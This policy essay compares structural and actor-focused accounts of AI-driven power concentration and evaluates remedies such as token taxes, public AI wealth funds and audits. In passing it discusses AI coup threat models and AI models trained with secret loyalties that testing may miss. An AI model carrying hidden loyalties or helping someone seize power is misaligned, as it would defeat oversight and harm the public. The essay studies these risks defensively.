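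Someone who had protected the German parliament in 1930 would have made a dictatorship harder to establish without having to guess who would lead it. By January 1933 it was obvious that Hitler was the person to stop, but stopping him had become much harder. It still mattered who became dictator. Several conservative politicians also wanted to replace German democracy with authoritarian rule, and a dictatorship under one of them would probably have killed far fewer people. Knowing that parliament had been weakened would have helped to predict a dictatorship, but predicting what Hitler would do as dictator required knowing about him in particular.

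### Ranking positions instead of people

Structural writers sometimes rank actors too. Drago and Laine predict that autocracies will fall to the intelligence curse and that only democracies are likely to escape it, which ranks political systems by how likely their rulers are to abandon their people. *The Intelligence Curse* also lists the organisations that would probably control advanced AI: AI companies, the states where they are based, and the firms that supply chips, robots, raw materials and electricity. The list is unordered, but it excludes almost everybody else.

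Drago and Laine's list of actors overlaps heavily with the coup report's. Both include the people who run AI companies and the states that host those companies. The main difference is in what these actors are expected to do. Davidson and his co-authors worry that someone will use such a position to seize power, while Drago and Laine worry that whoever holds it will respond to its incentives by neglecting everyone else.

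A ranking of positions deals with part of the replaceability problem. In the example of the five rivals, the front-runner might be the chief executive of the leading AI company. Firing the chief executive would reduce the total only from 20% to 18%, because 8 points would pass to others. If 6 of those points would go to a rival who takes over the same job, restricting what any chief executive of that company can do would block them too, and would reduce the total to 12%. The other 2 points would still pass to people in other positions, such as a government official who gained from the company's weakness.

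It is less clear which features of a position should determine its rank. Drago and Laine emphasise democracy. Hadshar mentioned to 80,000 Hours that what matters may instead be how much of a state's revenue comes from a single source. On that view, Norway may have stayed democratic partly because it relies on oil much less than the Gulf states or Equatorial Guinea do.

These two ideas lead to different rankings. If democracy is what protects people, the United States should be much safer than an autocracy that gets the same share of its revenue from AI. If the revenue share matters more, the United States could become one of the most dangerous cases, because it hosts most of the leading AI companies. The studies of oil discoveries described earlier partly support the first idea, but they aren't conclusive, because no democracy in them depended entirely on oil.

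Jones and Olken's findings help to show when ranking positions is enough. If courts, parties and legislatures restrain a leader, the office may matter more than its holder, so a ranking that ignores names leaves out little. But two people may behave very differently in the same office if nothing restrains them. A ranking of positions could correctly identify an unconstrained presidency as dangerous, and citizens would still need to know how the next president is likely to use it.

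The list of positions will also change. In the Apex scenario, the council that ends up running American AI doesn't exist in 2029, so no ranking made before then could have included a seat on it. Real governments also create powerful offices in emergencies, often with less scrutiny than they give an ordinary appointment. An analyst who ranks positions would need to revise the list whenever a government reorganised its control of AI, and to look especially closely at offices without established limits.

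A broader ranking could cover some of the risk that nobody plans. An analyst could ask who would have power if everyone followed their incentives, as well as which positions would let someone stage a coup. The list would then include the technology executives in Hadshar's story about American elections, even though none of them plotted anything. If 10 of the 15 points in the example came from cases like this, the ranking would miss only the other 5, where no person would be in control at the end, so there would be no human position to rank.

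## Whether a structural account can guide action

Even a poor ranking of actors shows a government whom to watch, but a government told only that the danger lies in incentives may not know where to start. Advice is usable if it specifies who should act, by what means, on what signal and by when. "Change the incentives" specifies none of these. An example that specifies all four, whether or not it is a good idea, is "Parliament should pass a law before the next election that makes the finance ministry tax AI use at 10% once labour's share of income falls below 45%."

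Kulveit and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". But a diagnosis can be correct and useful without a cure. In 1882, Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, about sixty years before doctors had a drug that cured it. In the meantime, knowing the cause helped cities limit the spread of the disease.

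### What the two main texts propose

Kulveit and colleagues group their proposals under four headings. Researchers would measure how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's. Governments would limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to keep people involved in important sectors. Faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests would strengthen human influence. Under the last heading, aligning whole systems, they call for basic research into how a civilisation of people and AI systems could keep serving human values.

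Drago and Laine make specific proposals under three headings. To avert catastrophes, they want governments to fund crash programmes like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines, and to require companies that synthesise DNA to screen their customers. To diffuse AI, they want tools that make workers more productive, models that people can run and adapt themselves, and a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards. To democratise institutions, they want campaign finance reform, better anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures fast enough to check an executive that uses AI.

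| Remedy | Who acts | By what means | On what signal | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | Researchers | Statistics on AI's role in the economy, culture and politics | None needed | Not stated |
| Limit AI's influence | Legislators, by implication | Oversight rules, ownership limits, taxes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Strengthen human influence | Not stated | Faster democracy, AI delegates | Not stated | Not stated |
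| Align whole systems | Researchers | Basic research | None needed | Not stated |
| Avert catastrophes | Governments, engineers | Crash programmes, DNA screening | None needed | Before a disaster leads governments to centralise AI |
| Diffuse AI | Start-ups, investors, legislators | Tools for workers, open models, ban on AI ownership | None needed | Before AI can do most work alone |
| Democratise institutions | Legislators | Finance and corruption laws, faster courts | None needed | Before AGI |

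Both texts give better guidance on what to do than on when to do it. Kulveit and colleagues treat the thresholds beyond which people's influence is badly damaged as an open research question. Measurement therefore has to come first, because without thresholds nobody can say when to apply the other remedies. A legislature could start by requiring large companies to report how much they let AI systems spend without human approval. But a company could comply by paying someone to approve everything. Reporting how often people overruled the system, and whether their decisions stood, would be more informative.

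Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that limits on AI would last. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that adopt limits may fall behind those that don't. They expect such measures to be mostly "stopgaps". Drago and Laine defend temporary measures more firmly. They accept that better tools will not keep workers necessary forever, but argue that each extra year gives people time to acquire skills, savings and a share of the AI economy. They particularly fear that full automation could happen within the same election cycle in which a society first takes it seriously.

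There may be less time than Drago and Laine thought. In April 2025 they used METR's trend at the time to project that AI would need almost seven years to complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of tasks AI could complete at that reliability, as measured by METR, was doubling every 4.2 months instead of every seven. At that pace, the same growth would take about four years, until roughly the middle of 2029. Drago and Laine expected vaguer work that depends on context to take longer.

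Drago and Laine's final chapter addresses officials, think tanks, AI company staff, venture capitalists and ambitious young people. But the companies best placed to build tools for workers could often earn more by replacing the workers. Drago and Laine were encouraged by Cursor, a coding tool that leaves the programmer in charge and was then the fastest-growing AI start-up. However, Anthropic's heavy use of Claude to write its own code suggests that customers who want help with their work can fairly quickly come to want to delegate it.

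### A tax on AI use

Some remedies would give people money but no leverage over whoever provides it. People have leverage if they can withhold something a government or company needs, such as their work, taxes or votes. This difference matters because the most detailed proposals of 2026 mostly concern money.

AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. If it were set at 10%, an AI company would pay a consumer's government ten cents for each dollar the consumer spent on tokens.

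The cloud company whose computers run the model would calculate the tax and report it to the government. It would first try to verify the number of tokens without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of similar models, much as Norway has done with oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet solved the technical problems with the first two methods. For now, every audit would need the third, which is harder to write into law because it could expose trade secrets.

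The tax proposal has two other serious gaps. A company that ran an open model on its own chips would escape the tax unless governments tracked the chips. The United States could also retaliate against countries that taxed its AI companies, as it threatened to do over taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a coalition such as the European Union would be harder to intimidate than one country.

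The proposal is fairly clear about who should act and how, but vague about when. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Yet in response to the objection that the tax would discourage innovation, they suggest phasing it in only once AI profits reach transformative levels. The two ideas are compatible if a legislature passes the law early and the tax starts automatically once companies' profits pass a threshold. Irwin and colleagues suggest a profit threshold but give no figure. A later government that no longer cared about its citizens could repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public.

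They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation, because a company that learned to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation would halve its computation tax. But their token tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also halve if competition forced the company to pass its savings on to customers. Only a fixed charge per token would avoid this.

A token tax would raise revenue without giving citizens much leverage. It would give a government some reason to want residents who could afford AI, but if most of them lived on public payments, the government would be taxing money it had just handed out. At a 10 percent tax rate, someone who received 20,000 a year from the state and spent 1,000 of it on AI would return only 100, so the revenue would not give the government a reason to keep making the payments.

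The tax would also do little to protect jobs. Irwin and colleagues present it as one of several robot taxes, which are meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. But their proposal exempts sales to businesses, and businesses are the ones that choose between machines and workers.

### A public stake in AI companies

Ownership could give people more leverage than a tax, because shares usually carry votes. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a stake in the largest American AI companies. According to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would owe a one-time tax of 50% of their equity 90 days after the bill became law. Seven commissioners, including one representing labour, would manage the fund that held the shares. The president would nominate them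 from a list that Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them. Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its value in direct payments and other support.

This is the most usable of the proposals by the four-part test. It specifies who pays the tax, who collects it, the level of sales that triggers it and the deadline. But Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Some of the mechanics are also awkward. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, points out that companies would have to pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would need to issue another 100 for the public to own half of it. If it issued only 50, the public would own a third.

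*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from the senator's office, puts the fund's estimated value at $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5% would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person. That is about 1% of US national income and roughly a fifth of the transfer that Marginal Revolution estimated for its most drastic scenario.

Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that voting shares and equal representation on company boards would let the government block decisions that hurt citizens. That would be real leverage, but seven commissioners would exercise it on the public's behalf, and citizens could influence them only through elections. The bill would therefore shift the burden of protecting people onto the state, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. A president who filled the commission with allies would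 also gain a say in every leading AI company at once. The bill's limit of four commissioners from any one party would help as long as Congress and the courts enforced it.

Public ownership would also make the government profit when AI companies replaced workers. A legislator who wanted to slow automation would have to tell voters that their dividend might fall. In a state that already depended heavily on AI companies, this incentive could worsen the intelligence curse.

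Sanders cites Alaska, whose oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the dividend to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the money. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full payments, but the 2025 dividend was still only $1,000. Alaskans cared about the dividend and their votes gave them leverage over it, but not enough to secure the amount.

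AI companies have suggested milder versions. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a public wealth fund among its policy ideas. Fortune (2026) reported in April that AI companies would provide some of the initial money and that the fund would pay its returns directly to citizens. Sam Altman had also been pitching a government stake to the administration well before Sanders announced his plan, according to Fortune (2026). By July, a 5% stake in OpenAI was under discussion, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026).

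Anthropic announced a fund of its own in October. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares, if shareholders agreed, and could receive another 2% each time the company's value rose by half. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year. At that valuation, paying out 5% of the fund each year would distribute $2.5 billion, or about $7 per American. The companies have not settled who will choose the beneficiaries, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, and a fund inside the company would give the public no votes.

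A small government stake could reduce the public's influence. Tech Policy Press warns that companies may find it cheaper to give up some equity than to face strict regulation or a break-up. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of government stakes.

The American record so far gives some support to the sceptics. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals for shares or options on shares since the start of Trump's second term, and quotes an analyst who says Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". The deals show that a government can acquire shares quickly, but the officials who negotiate the deals gain more influence than the public does.

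The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, proposes a "universal basic share", which would limit how much of the world's wealth any person or small group could hold. The limit addresses concentration directly, but a single country could hardly enforce it, and Basu doesn't say who would set it.

Drago and Laine hope that in the long run each person will have AI agents that act for them and rely on their judgement and local knowledge. The agents' work would earn the person an income, which the state would tax. If the person's judgement improved the agents' work, they could withhold something valuable. Otherwise, they would have an income but no more leverage than any other small investor.

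### Measures aimed at particular actors

People who worry about power grabs can usually say who should do what. 80,000 Hours suggests that auditors check AI models for secret loyalties, that developers train models to follow the law, and that governments protect whistleblowers. Contracts between AI companies and governments could prevent either side from gaining too much influence. When the best systems are too dangerous to release, Congress and outside auditors could still have access to them.

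Some of these measures have an obvious signal and deadline. A defence ministry could refuse to put an AI system into service until it had passed an audit. A law could let the president command military AI but require the legislature's consent to change which orders the systems would refuse. Structural measures rarely have a clear signal or deadline, because a country does not stop needing its workers on a particular day.

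Still, the list is incomplete. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that secret loyalties could be hard to find even with rigorous testing, and that nobody knows how much of the problem would remain if governments adopted every measure. Outside oversight of AI companies could also strengthen the officials who carry it out. And if structural writers are right, a country with law-abiding AI systems and fairly elected leaders could pass every audit and still neglect its people, because its government would have no financial reason to educate them.

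### Where the two approaches agree and conflict

Faster courts and legislatures would help against both kinds of danger. A court that could rule within hours might stop a president's illegal order to military AI systems, and could help thousands of citizens whose benefits an AI system had wrongly cut. Human control over the use of force would make a coup harder and keep the state partly dependent on people. Public information about what AI systems can do and who is using them would help auditors look for plotters and researchers measure people's loss of influence. Governments could adopt these measures first, since they are worth having whichever account is closer to the truth.

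The main conflict is over who should have access to powerful AI. Someone who fears terrorists or rogue AI systems might want to put all frontier development into one closely guarded government project. A single developer would have no rivals to race and could spend more time on safety. Drago and Laine think such a project is the most likely way to trigger the intelligence curse, because it would control both the technology and, once AI had replaced most workers, the economy. They compare it to the temporary dictatorship that Lenin's followers promised would wither away.

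80,000 Hours takes a position between the two. It favours sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and with several trusted bodies when it isn't. This gives structural writers only part of what they want. Giving Congress access, for example, would make a secret takeover harder, but it would not help small firms compete or keep employees useful.

The right balance depends partly on how much harm one person could do with a powerful model. If DNA screening and other defences worked well, wide access would be much easier to justify. If they failed, someone could use a downloaded model to help start a pandemic, and nobody could recall the copies. Drago and Laine expect governments would then centralise AI quickly and be slow to give up their new powers. Good defences are therefore important even to people who care mainly about keeping power widely spread.

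### What the laws and accords of 2026 cover

The rules that governments and companies had agreed on by late 2026 mostly concern safety and misuse. According to The National, the voluntary White House accord of September encourages AI companies to monitor models during training, empower an internal team to check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and appoint an independent committee. None of these measures addresses how much companies or governments still need people's work.

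The main state laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and California's also protects whistleblowers. Neither limits how far AI may replace workers or changes how governments raise revenue.

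The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the subject, because it classes AI that helps to hire, promote or dismiss people as high-risk. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties attached to that classification until December 2027. They should protect workers from unfair decisions by AI systems, but they will not help someone whose employer no longer needs any workers.

A few measures could at least provide better data on job losses from AI. Since 2025 New York has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether automation contributed. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report job losses related to AI. Such reports would show where companies were replacing workers, but they would miss companies that stopped hiring beginners, unless employers also had to report vacancies they left unfilled because of AI.

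Lawmakers understandably started with safety. A cyberattack happens on a particular date and usually has an identifiable source, while the data on jobs and taxes do not yet show a large fall in the need for people. But a legislature that waited for clear evidence would have to design a new tax system while its old one was failing.

### Responsibility without blame

Structural explanations can sound like excuses for the powerful. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI companies are "incentivized to push against some forms of AI regulation". That is true, but it makes lobbying sound like something that happens to a company. An executive could say the market left the company no choice and a competitor would have done the same.

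The political philosopher Iris Marion Young dealt with this problem in *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011. She describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy finds another flat she can just about afford, but she doesn't have the three months' rent the landlord wants as a deposit. She may become homeless even though nobody she has dealt with has broken the law or treated her especially badly.

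Young thought it was usually a mistake to look for a culprit in such cases, but also a mistake to conclude that nobody was responsible. People who help sustain an unjust structure through their ordinary actions share a responsibility to change it, which they can do only by acting with others. How much each should do depends on their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise.

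These criteria help decide who should act, which is the first part of the four-part test. The head of a leading AI company has much power over how quickly AI replaces people, and its shareholders benefit. Graduates who can't find a first job have an obvious interest in change but little power, while a trade union or professional association can already organise. An executive who couldn't stop automation alone could still publish figures on the jobs the company's products replace, or support a tax that its rivals would also have to pay. Replaceability may excuse a company for not slowing down alone, but not for lobbying against a rule that would bind all its competitors equally.

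Young did not want to abolish blame. Someone who secretly trained an army's AI systems to obey them would be guilty in the ordinary sense, whatever pressures they were under. Martha Nussbaum argued in the book's foreword that Young was still too lenient, because people who have a responsibility to act and do nothing eventually deserve blame. That seems right, and it is another reason to want specific advice. It would be hard to prove that a minister had neglected a duty to "change the incentives", but anyone could see whether a ministry had missed a legal deadline for publishing its figures.
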